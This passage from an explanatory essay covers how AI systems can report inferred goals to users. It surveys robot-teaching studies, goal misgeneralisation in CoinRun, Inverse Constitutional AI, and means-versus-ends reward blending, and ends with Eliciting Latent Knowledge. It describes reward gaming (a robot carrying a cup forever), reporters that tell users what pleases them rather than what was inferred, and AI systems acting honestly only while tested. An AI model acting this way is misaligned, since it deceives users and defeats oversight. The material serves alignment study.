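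Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone first taught without seeing the predictions. Huang and colleagues chose this order because seeing the predictions first would have taught people how the learner worked. They tried to limit the effect of practice by giving everyone a trial round and a quiz on the rules.

They then repeated the task with 17 students and a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nobody told the students what the head movements meant, but nine worked it out. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show it had understood. The signals helped the robot learn better from the nine who understood them, but not from the other eight. The nine may also have been better teachers in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of understanding the signal. The experiment does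 show how easily people can mistake a report of a wrong guess for a sign of agreement.

The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. In the online study, the virtual learner's speed varied in the same way, and this made no significant difference to how well people taught. A robot should probably state its confidence explicitly if the user needs to know it.

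A predicted action also shows only the learner's best guess. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, built a system that displays the alternatives too. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers where they want it to go. In one task the robot has to put away a cup, and it considers eight possible goals, because the cup can go at the front or back of either of two shelves, upright or on its side. The robot uses the noisy-choice model to update the probability of each goal after every joystick movement.

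The person wears a headset that draws a path to each possible goal over their view of the room. Likely paths turn bright orange, and unlikely ones fade until they disappear. A wristband squeezes when the robot needs help and vibrates to suggest a useful direction. For example, it vibrates at the top and bottom if the robot needs input on which shelf to use.

To decide when to use the wristband, the robot calculates

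need for help = sum over goals of P(goal) × (value of the best move for that goal − value of the robot's planned move)

While the arm is far from the shelves, almost the same move works for both, so the result is close to zero and the robot doesn't alert the person. Near the shelves, moving towards the gap between them works for neither, so the result rises above the alert threshold. The same rule would apply to goal reports in general. Even a robot that is very uncertain about its user's goal doesn't need to interrupt if every likely goal calls for the same next step.

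Ten participants tried four displays while playing a game on a screen that faced away from the robot. The displays were the headset, the wristband, both together, and an ordinary window on the game screen that showed the probabilities and text alerts. Game scores were higher whenever people wore the wristband, presumably because they didn't have to keep checking on the robot. Compared with the window or the wristband alone, the headset and wristband together significantly reduced the time people spent steering (p < 0.01), but the headset alone did not.

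Mullen and colleagues also report that the combination gave the highest "teaching efficiency", the final probability of the correct goal divided by the time spent steering. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because less steering raises the score even if the robot learns nothing more. The headset was uncomfortable and did about as well as the window, so a screen with a wristband might work equally well.

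The list of goals and the timing of the reports both limit what we can learn from the study about reporting goals. The engineers wrote the list, and it always included the correct goal. The robot also acted while it was reporting, with 40% of each movement coming from its own plan and 60% from the joystick. Acting while reporting is reasonable when a person has a hand on the controls and a mistake wastes only a few seconds. When there is hot coffee near a laptop, the robot should show the competing paths before it moves its arm.

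### The coin and the right-hand wall

In many tasks nobody can list the rival goals in advance. Aligned AI, a company that Stuart Armstrong co-founded after his work on riggable learning, developed a method to generate them from data. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin.

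In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. The test levels put the coin in random places. An agent that has learned to go right will still run and jump skilfully there, but it will pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels did this. On test levels it got the coin 59.13% of the time, barely more than the 55.50% for a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random. In one level it ran past the coin and then jumped up and down against the right-hand wall.

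Aligned AI's method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), starts with the same training levels and learns which situations earned a reward. It then explores 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards and saves images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing the two sets of images, it produces two reward functions that both fit the training levels but differ on the new ones. One is for reaching the right-hand end and the other is for reaching the coin.

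The program can then show a person two images, each scoring high under one of the reward functions, and ask which is correct. After the person picks the coin, the agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen reward function to score itself. If nobody is available to choose, a "prudent" version pursues the average of the two reward functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Human choice |
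|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% | None |
| Standard | 59.13% | None |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | None |
| ACE | 71.70% | One, between two images |

Accounts of how much help ACE needs appear to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues write that it uses "no new reward information in the new environment", but also that it gets a single bit of information from a person. Kahn (2023) reports in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that the agent needed 50 examples to learn the correct objective.

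The 50 examples are unlabeled levels that ACE explores to find out where its candidate goals differ. The single bit is the person's choice between two images. "No new reward information" means that the agent got no signal from the game about whether it had succeeded on a new level. But the person's choice is information about the reward in any ordinary sense, so the claim is strictly true only of the prudent agent, which scored 65%.

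Kahn describes ACE as testing its two hypotheses against the new data until it finds an objective that fits, and doesn't mention a human choice. But the 72% score he reports is one that Armstrong and colleagues obtained with a human choice. The new levels alone could not have determined the right goal, because they contain no evidence about which goal the designers had in mind. Armstrong and colleagues say the agent will eventually be able to choose for itself, but leave this to later papers.

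One bit was enough because there were only two candidates. With eight, a person would need to make at least three such choices. The report should also offer "neither" as an answer, in case both candidates are wrong. The images have to show situations where the goals conflict, so a picture of the agent reaching a coin at the right-hand wall would not work.

The test is encouraging because a person could correct a serious mistake in seconds, without knowing anything about reward functions. However, ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it generates its candidates. The pair of goals in this game was also well known before the test. The final agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the score alone doesn't separate failures caused by a poor reward function from those caused by clumsy jumping.

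Armstrong told Kahn that a system like ACE might one day work with a language model to express its objective in words. Other researchers have already used language models to turn people's choices into written goals.

### From ratings to written principles

Companies that train language models collect large numbers of ratings in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. The ratings rarely include reasons, and nobody can read thousands of them to work out what they have in common. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress them into a short list of principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers by a list of principles that people have written. The inverse method starts with the judgements and produces the principles:

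1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for each pair.
2. The program groups principles that say nearly the same thing.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to each pair, and says whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
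5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or that point to the wrong answer too often. It ranks the others by how many more choices they get right than wrong, and keeps the top few.

To test the principles, the researchers give them to a language model and ask it to rate new pairs. If the principles capture what people wanted, the model's choices should match theirs. Random guessing would match half.

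This test has a weakness, because a language model may already share people's tastes. On AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs with human ratings, GPT-4o did about as well without any principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every rating, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed ratings. With principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the ratings on new pairs. When the researchers extracted principles from 324 pairs, the figures were 34% without principles and 61% with them.

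The principles clearly carry information about the ratings, since the model could not have learned to prefer bad answers from anywhere else. They also leave out a lot, since about a third of the choices were still wrong. And they depend on a capable model to apply them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles for the reversed ratings.

The method can also work with very little data. Findeis and colleagues extracted three principles for each of two people, who had rated only 9 and 12 pairs. Each person's principles helped a model reproduce that person's ratings but worked less well for the other person's. This comes close to a goal report for an individual. However, the researchers had too few ratings to set any aside, so they tested the principles on the same ratings that had produced them.

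Written principles are most useful when they reveal something people would not endorse. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of the answer pairs in two large collections, and matched people's choices 57% of the time in one and 58% in the other. Few people would say they want longer answers for their own sake. Another principle, which favoured numbered lists, applied to 12% of AlpacaEval pairs but matched people's choices in about 73% of those. If engineers see principles like these before they train a model on the ratings, they can remove them or collect better data.

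A principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. For example, people may have picked longer answers because those answers were more complete. Findeis and colleagues warn that very different lists of principles can reproduce the same ratings equally well, the same kind of ambiguity as in the coffee demonstrations. A principle that fits the ratings may also differ from what a reward model trained on them has learned internally.

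*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) later pointed out the more basic problem that a list of principles doesn't determine a decision without a rule for combining them. Suppose the list favours accurate, short and polite answers. One answer is accurate but long and blunt, and the other is wrong but short and polite. A majority vote picks the wrong answer by two principles to one. If accuracy has the best record of predicting people's choices, a rule that gives priority to the most reliable principle picks the accurate answer.

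Clifford and colleagues compared several ways of combining principles, using three collections of ratings and six language models. When a language model read the whole list of principles and chose, it matched 64.5% of people's choices on average. A majority vote among the principles matched 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The language model may have done better because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, in which case the list doesn't fully explain its accuracy.

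Models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they chose the same answer about 72% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed about 80% of the time, so random variation explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

Their improved method, ICAI+, tests each principle on a small sample, discards the poor ones and rewrites the mediocre ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. This raised the majority vote's score to 64.6%, against 65.5% for the language model, and the two methods now agreed on 78% of pairs. The majority vote was therefore almost as accurate as the language model, with the advantage that anyone can follow how it reaches its answer. Better wording did little to make different models agree on what a principle means.

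*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) revises the original method and lists poor scalability and weak results on AlpacaEval among the remaining problems. Clifford and colleagues mention two further variants. One uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break data down into separate features, to find patterns in the ratings. The other has simulated personas debate the principles.

### Matching the form to the user and the task

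For a physical task that the user can judge by eye, the best report is probably a clip with a sentence. The coffee robot could say "I don't think the laptop matters to you" and show the cup passing it. The sentence directs the user to the relevant part of the clip, and the clip shows how close the cup would come to the laptop. A user who objects can then correct the distance, and the robot can identify what they are correcting. No study described here tested this exact combination, but it addresses the main weakness that Merker and colleagues found in each form alone.

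If the user is busy, the robot should display its current guess and interrupt only when the likely goals call for different actions. It should also explain its signals beforehand, since about half of the students misread a robot that was looking directly at its answer.

A choice between pictures suits people with no technical knowledge, as long as there are only a few candidate goals and they lead to visibly different results. It works when the candidates are reaching a coin and reaching a wall, but it would not work for two email assistants that write the same polite reply, one to be helpful and the other to end the conversation.

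Weights suit engineers who know the features and need to check trade-offs. The weights are easier to check when written as exchange rates. Most other users could check the trade-offs through a few difficult cases instead. A writing assistant could list "accurate", "short" and "polite", then show which answer it would choose when they conflict. The user could correct the choice without assigning a number to politeness.

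The report should also include examples produced by the same system that will act on the goal, working from the same version of it. Otherwise, the goal the user approves may differ from the one the system acts on. If the user approves a sentence but the robot's arm follows a set of weights, the user hasn't approved the trade-offs in those weights. A list of principles can have a similar problem if a different language model applies them, because that model may interpret them differently.

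## Giving feedback on a reported goal

Once the coffee robot has reported its goal, the user has to decide whether to approve it. This is harder than judging a trip, where the user watches the cup pass the laptop and only has to decide whether they like what they saw. To judge a goal such as "you want the cup level and the coffee quickly", the user has to work out what the robot would do with it in situations neither of them has met, and then decide whether they would like the results. It is much easier to check whether the sentence sounds like something they want, but a bad goal can pass that check.

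### Means mistaken for ends

The user wants the cup level because tilted cups spill. If the robot asks whether a level cup is good, the user will say yes, meaning that it prevents spills. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a system learns from people's choices without distinguishing what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

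The paper distinguishes the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also counts what it leads to. Formally, the value V is the total amount by which future rewards exceed their long-run average, for someone who starts in that state and acts as well as possible. A learned reward function r̂ blends the two if

r̂ = (1 − κ) × r + κ × V

where r is the true reward and κ is the degree of blending, from just above 0 to 1. The definition also allows r̂ to differ by a positive scale factor and a constant, since neither affects which behaviour is best.

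The main example has three states, which for the coffee robot can be waiting for an order, carrying the cup, and delivering the coffee. Suppose waiting is worth 0, carrying is worth −1 because the arm gets in people's way, and delivering is worth 100. At each step, a waiting robot has a 1 in 98 chance of getting an order. Once it is carrying a cup, it can deliver the coffee at the next step or keep carrying it for any number of steps. After a delivery, it returns to waiting.

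A robot that does its job spends on average 98 steps waiting, one carrying and one delivering. It earns 99 points over those 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. Formulas in the extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), give the value of each state, here measured from waiting:

| State | Reward | Value | Blend with κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying | −1 | 97.02 | 3.90 |
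| Delivering | 100 | 99.01 | 99.95 |

Carrying a cup has a high value because a delivery is only one step away. Under the blended reward, normal service earns (3.90 + 99.95) / 100, or about 1.04 per step. Carrying the cup forever earns 3.90 per step, so a robot that maximises the blended reward picks up the first cup and never delivers it. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any κ above about 0.02 has the same effect.

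Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of blending, however small, once the delivery is valuable enough and orders are rare enough. The extra rewards in the corridor example did no harm because a walker who turned back lost what they had gained. Here the robot gains a little at every step it spends carrying and never loses any of it.

Ordinary training can produce this blend. People comparing two short clips tend to consider what would happen next, but the usual noisy-choice model counts only the rewards inside each clip. Suppose people choose by the rewards in the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. If every clip shows a single step, and both clips in each pair start in the same state, then with enough comparisons the learned reward is the value, so κ = 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

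Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good therapy. Early in treatment, a therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. If the AI treats that minute as an end in itself, it can keep asking for one minute indefinitely, whereas a cured patient would stop coming.

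The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper concedes that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit the formula exactly. Still, the example shows that the danger is greatest when the end is hard to reach often and the means is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. For each item in a goal report, the user can ask whether the robot could keep doing it without ever reaching the end it is meant to serve.

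A better model of people's choices would also help. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that the learner use the same choices to estimate both what the person finds good in itself and what they expect to follow from each state. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and compares two clips of it moving. In the shorter clip, the robot moves left, away from the treasure. The person might still prefer that clip if they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure.

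A learner that assumes the person understands the grid would infer that they want the robot on the left. A learner that separately estimates what the person expects to happen can attribute the choice to a false belief and still identify the goal. Marklund and Van Roy prove this assuming that some reward function captures what the person wants and that their choices between clips fit one consistent picture of the future, accurate or not. With a goal report, the robot can also ask the user directly whether they would still want the cup level if nothing could spill.

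### When people are unsure what they value

That question assumes the user knows the answer. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argue that people often don't know their own values and have to learn about them from evidence. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh", which sounds like someone correcting a belief. On this account, feelings of pleasure or disgust are evidence about a person's values, not the values themselves, and people weigh them as they would any other evidence.

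In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a diner tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and therefore rates the dish highly. The diner then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers the rating. On learning that the dish is healthy, the diner raises the rating again without any new feeling, because the diner already believes that health matters. Finally, the diner reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. The diner would have felt disgusted whatever they valued, so the disgust is weaker evidence than it seemed, and the diner partly reverses the earlier cut.

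Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose the coffee robot's user feels uneasy on reading that the cup will pass near the laptop. They may care about the laptop, or a colleague's spill yesterday may have left them jumpy. Say that each has a 30% chance of being true, independently, that either would certainly cause the unease, and that nothing else would. Then:

P(cares about the laptop | uneasy) = 0.30 / (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.59

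P(cares about the laptop | uneasy, and jumpy after the spill) = 0.30

The user's unease is good evidence until they remember the spill, after which it is no longer evidence. A robot that records only "the user objected" can't know to discount the objection, so it should also ask what prompted it.

Critics of this account argue that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing and not about their values. They also argue that when a teenager's ideals fade, the teenager's values have changed, and no hidden value was there all along. Wentworth and Lorell reply that they are describing how people reason, and that people treat their values as something to discover. Whether anything real corresponds to those beliefs is, they say, a separate question.

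A harder objection concerns which feelings to discount. Someone who loves singing may find it meaningless while they are ill. They could conclude that illness distorts their feelings, or that they value singing only when healthy. Both conclusions fit everything they have ever felt, so two people with the same history could disagree, and no further evidence would settle it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that some of this uncertainty may remain, and say that it also occurs in ordinary statistical models. This limits what a goal report can establish. If the evidence can't settle which feelings count, the user has to decide, and the robot should record the answer as the user's decision and not as something it discovered.

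The experimental evidence suggests that unsettled preferences are common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of research on how people answer questions. In a 1964 study, many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political questions months apart. People also answer differently when a doctor describes a treatment by its survival rate instead of its death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever seems relevant at the time. The second group's answers still contain some information.

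Ghafouri and colleagues also examined two collections of ratings used in research on training language models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority view of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so the figure probably overstates the effect of raters having no real opinion. The researchers think people often have stable preferences between two concrete answers that clearly differ in quality. They are more doubtful that people have stable preferences on abstract or unfamiliar questions about values, which people would have to answer to give feedback on many goal reports.

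People may also defend a preference they never had. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants did not report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

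The coffee robot's user would probably notice more than the participants did, because they were judging unfamiliar text and could not see the two answers side by side. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though they let most of them pass. But a goal report often begins with a claim about the user's past choices, and a user who reads "you preferred the quick route" may start explaining why they did. The robot can reduce this risk by showing the original choice, with both routes, beside its conclusion.

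### Correcting a belief without changing a value

A report can change the user's mind in legitimate ways. If the user objects to the short route because they think the cup is open, the robot should be able to point out that the cup has a lid. But it should not be able to persuade them to stop caring about the laptop.

Armstrong proposes a rule of this kind in *Oracle AI*, for a system that only answers questions. Such a system could mislead people to achieve its own goals. Requiring strictly accurate answers isn't enough, because such an answer might be a useless list of the positions of atoms. Judging answers by people's reactions would give the system the same incentive as the household robot to influence those reactions. Armstrong suggests requiring the system to make people's beliefs about the question as accurate as possible while leaving their values unchanged, or nearly so. He adds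 that several other constraints would be necessary.

Armstrong suspects that separating beliefs from values will be difficult, because so much would follow from being able to do it. People who replied to him doubted that values are stable enough to treat as fixed. One pointed out that people have fairly stable preferences between some outcomes, but that their brains don't calculate a number for every possible state of the world. Armstrong answered that human values have varied only a little compared with the range of values an AI could produce, so treating them as fixed might be close enough.

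Wentworth and Lorell's account makes it harder to separate correcting a user's beliefs from changing what the user wants. If people hold beliefs about their own values, then telling a user "your unease is left over from yesterday's spill" corrects a belief and may also change what they want from the robot. The same sentence could be a helpful reminder or could talk the user out of a sound objection.

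For narrow tasks, the robot can test which of the two has happened by changing the facts again. If the user accepts the short route after learning about the lid, the robot can ask about an open cup. If the user still wants the detour for an open cup, the lid changed their expectations and their goal is the same as before. If they now accept the short route for open cups too, something other than the lid changed their mind, and the robot should not treat the new answer as a correction. The test works because the fact about the lid has a clear limit, which few facts about how to run a company or a city have.

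### Approving the words

A sentence has no visible consequences, so people may judge it by how it reads. In the best recent test of this, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two lists of ten principles for a language model. The method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* produced one list from people's choices between answers. A new method, GCAI, produced the other, half from people's written reasons for their choices and half from general statements about how AI should behave.

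The researchers showed both complete lists to 51 people and individual principles from each to another 50. They also trained a small language model on each list and gave both models the same 100 prompts, which were designed to provoke harmful answers:

| | GCAI list | Inverse method's list |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred the whole list for their own use | 41 | 10 |
| Average agreement with single principles, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
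| Average fairness rating of single principles, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Model's answers with harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Model's answers with discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

People who read the principles one at a time agreed with almost all of them and had no significant preference between the lists. Their fairness ratings even favoured the list whose model gave discriminatory answers. People who read the complete lists strongly preferred the one whose model behaved better. They most often cited factual accuracy, and all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured that list. Readers can notice an omission, such as the lack of any principle about safety, only when they see the whole list.

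The comparison has limits. The researchers judged the models' answers themselves to avoid exposing participants to offensive material. The two models also did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. No participant saw both the principles and the resulting behaviour, so the study can't show whether the same person would approve a list of principles and then reject the behaviour it produced.

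*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI, came closer to that. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of a series of contentious questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. In a follow-up study, 982 people, most of whom had taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. Individuals preferred the answer that did better on the stated criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

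The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order. This is partly because people disagree, and a single score can't match all of them. The group's stated criteria are therefore a reasonable guide to the group's choices but a weak guide to any one person's. A goal report usually has one reader, so the robot should test its sentence against that reader's own choices.

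People can also approve a list of principles because they haven't had to choose between its items. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses a finding that a large share of the data used to train models involves cases where the relevant principles conflict or none of them decides the matter. Whoever applies the principles in these cases has to use their own judgement, so the principles in force can differ from the ones people approved. Some pairs of principles conflict far more often than others. In one collection of safety ratings, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that "be helpful" often conflicted with "avoid human-like identity", while "reject cruelty" never conflicted with "support democracy". A reviewer with limited time should ask about the pairs that conflict.

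Wording also affects how well a principle works. *C3AI* (2025) used five collections of human preferences and found that principles matched people's decisions better when they were positive and described behaviour than when they were negative or described a character trait. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" would therefore probably work better in a goal report than "don't be careless". If the user approves one and rejects the other, the robot has learned more about the wording than about the user. Rewording the goal catches this problem, but it doesn't catch a user who consistently reads a word in an unexpected way, for which examples are the best remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and both will give consistent answers.

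### Whether people need to review the goal at all

If human review is this unreliable, an AI system might do better to predict it. Suppose a system has written a constitution (a list of principles for training other models) for a committee to review. Some alignment researchers argue that the committee does not need to meet, because it is a physical system and a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict like the behavior of any other physical system. The AI could then use the prediction as feedback. It could also aim for an account of human values that does not depend on people's inconsistencies and disagreements. Supporters add that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a calculation inside the AI, because an AI can influence people.

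Researchers who want to combine human and AI judgement reply that someone has to check the predictions by asking people. They accept that people could do less once the predictions have proved accurate. But people's values change, so the checks would have to continue. A system that can tell when people are testing it could also predict honestly during the tests and differently afterwards.

Bell and colleagues give a reason for review that doesn't depend on accuracy. They regard the constitutions their method generates as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify. The method's scores don't count as support from those people, who have never seen the principles being scored. On this view, even a correct prediction of how people would vote doesn't replace the vote.

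The argument about manipulation is weaker than it looks, because a perfect prediction of a committee includes the committee's weaknesses. A system that searches for a constitution the predicted committee would approve can find one that exploits those weaknesses. It could manipulate the predicted verdict even though the actual members would be safe from pressure. A system that learns to predict what reviewers believe will also reproduce their factual mistakes, which matters again when checking whether reports are faithful.

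Language models standing in for reviewers have weaknesses too. Wu tested fifteen language models, released in 2025 or earlier, by calmly telling each one that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when the experimenter described the choice correctly and pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Newer models may give in less often, but this result is a reason to test any stand-in under pressure before relying on it.

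The AI can predict people's verdicts on thousands of cases, and people can judge a random sample without seeing the predictions. If they check 60 cases and agree with every prediction, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. This holds only for cases like those in the sample, and only if the AI can't tell which cases people will check. The AI can also direct people to the cases where its predictions are least certain.

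Asking people to review a goal can reveal useful information that a prediction of their response might miss. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people with the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI could have correctly predicted that people would mostly approve and still not known what to change. There is a strong case for asking people when a goal affects many of them or will be hard to revise. Asking also makes sense when a robot infers that the user standing next to it wants a cup of coffee, because it takes less effort than predicting the answer.

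### Reviewing the coffee robot's report

A reviewer can avoid many of these problems by asking which options the goal would favour in particular cases instead of whether it sounds right. Suppose the coffee robot reports that its user wants it to keep the cup level (weight 3) and move quickly (weight 1), and doesn't mind it passing near the laptop (weight 0). It adds that it assumed the user was paying attention to the laptop. For each case below, the user chooses before the robot shows which option its goal favours, so the robot's answer can't influence the user's choice.

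The review starts with *contrast cases*, pairs of situations that differ in one respect. With an open cup, the user prefers a level trip to a faster, tilted one, which matches the reported goal. The robot then asks about the same two trips with a sealed cup. The level trip still fits the reported goal better, but the user now prefers the faster one. The user wanted the cup kept level only to avoid spills, but the robot had reported it as a goal in itself.

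The robot next asks about cases where the rival explanations imply different choices. It shows the user two routes for an open cup, one passing 5 cm from the laptop and a detour that takes two seconds longer. The short route is better if the reported goal is right, but the detour is better if the user cares about the laptop and was just concentrating on the cup. The user picks the detour. They accept the short route when the robot repeats the question with a sealed cup, so their concern is coffee spilling on the laptop, not the cup's position.

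The last question is which outcome the reported goal would rate highest. The robot adds up the reward throughout a trip. If a level cup earns 3 points a second and full speed earns 1, a ten-second delivery with both earns 40 points. Circling the table at full speed for an hour with the cup level earns 14,400, so the best outcome under this goal is one in which the coffee never arrives. The user had not noticed that the report left out delivery, probably because delivery was too obvious to mention.

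The robot records which part of the report each objection affects:

| Case | Reported goal favours | User prefers | Part of the report to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cup, level or fast | Level | Fast | Level cup: a means, not an end |
| Open cup, close to the laptop or detour | Close to the laptop | Detour | The assumption about attention, and the laptop's weight |
| Sealed cup, close to the laptop or detour | Close to the laptop | Close to the laptop | Nothing |
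| Best possible outcome | Circling forever | Coffee on the desk | Missing goal: delivery |

Without this record, the robot might respond to all three objections by adjusting the weights. No set of weights on those features would resolve the last objection, because none of the features depends on whether the coffee arrives. Some objections require no change to the goal. If the user rejects the detour because they think the arm will hit a lamp, the robot can show them that the arm clears the lamp and ask again.

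The revised report might read: "You want the coffee to reach you soon, without any spills, especially on the laptop. Keeping the cup level matters only if it could spill." The robot should then go through every case again, including those where the user had agreed with it, because a correction can break something that worked. Clifford and colleagues take the same precaution in ICAI+ by instructing the language model to preserve the old principle's correct judgements when rewriting it.

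The new best outcome may reveal another problem, such as a cup that arrives fast enough to startle the user, and the review then needs another round. The review can stop when the user accepts the best outcome and the remaining rival explanations all lead to the same choice of routes. If the user has no opinion about a case, the robot should record that instead of forcing a choice, then ask again on another day in different words. Until the user's answers are consistent, the robot can take the detour, which adds two seconds.

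## Checking that the report matches what the system has learned

After the review, the coffee robot's user approves the statement that the coffee should arrive soon and without spills, especially on the laptop. This approval is only useful if the statement matches what the robot has inferred. A short program can print the inference if the robot stores it as three weights, but if it involves millions of numbers in a neural network, engineers have to train a model to put it into words, and those words can be wrong without anyone noticing.

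### A wrong inference and a pleasing report

Suppose the user does care about the laptop. The robot can make an error in what it infers, in what it reports, or in both:

| What the robot has inferred | What it reports | Error | User's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop doesn't matter | "The laptop doesn't matter to you" | Wrong inference, faithful report | Objects, and the robot can learn |
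| The laptop doesn't matter | "You want coffee kept away from the laptop" | Wrong inference, unfaithful report | Approves |
| The laptop matters | "The laptop doesn't matter to you" | Right inference, unfaithful report | Objects to a mistake the robot hasn't made |

If the robot faithfully reports a wrong inference, a careful user will catch the mistake. A report that pleases the user is more dangerous, because it correctly describes what they want and gives them nothing to object to. The arm may then pass right beside the laptop, because the robot still acts on what it inferred.

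### Translating what a system knows, or predicting what people believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts it has worked out but its trainers can't see. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some actions stop a thief, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

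The predictor can predict the video correctly only if it represents the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They consider training it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

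At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into terms that people use. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and answers with that. In simple situations the person would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers. They differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to detect, because only the translator reports it.

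When the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training favours the simulator over the translator. If they label 1,000 situations and mislabel 10 because a video misled them, a perfect translator matches 990 of their answers and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

The argument shows only that training could produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result in practice. They also assume that the predictor and the person both reason with tidy networks of variables. Real models are messier, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train.

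### Why goals are harder to check than diamonds

Christiano and colleagues chose the example of a diamond in a vault partly because the diamond's presence is a plain physical fact, which they contrast with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. An inferred goal is much harder to check than the contents of a vault, because the user can't look inside the robot to see what it has concluded. The user can only judge whether the report describes their goals correctly, which doesn't tell them whether it matches what the robot inferred.

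Training a reporter on users' approval therefore favours a simulator, which predicts what users would say about themselves, over a translator, which reports the goal the robot has inferred. This happens even when users make no mistakes. Suppose the robot infers the wrong goal in one household out of five. The translator reports the wrong goal in those households, so it wins approval 80% of the time, while the simulator wins approval every time. The two tie only in households where the robot has already inferred the right goal and the report has nothing to correct.

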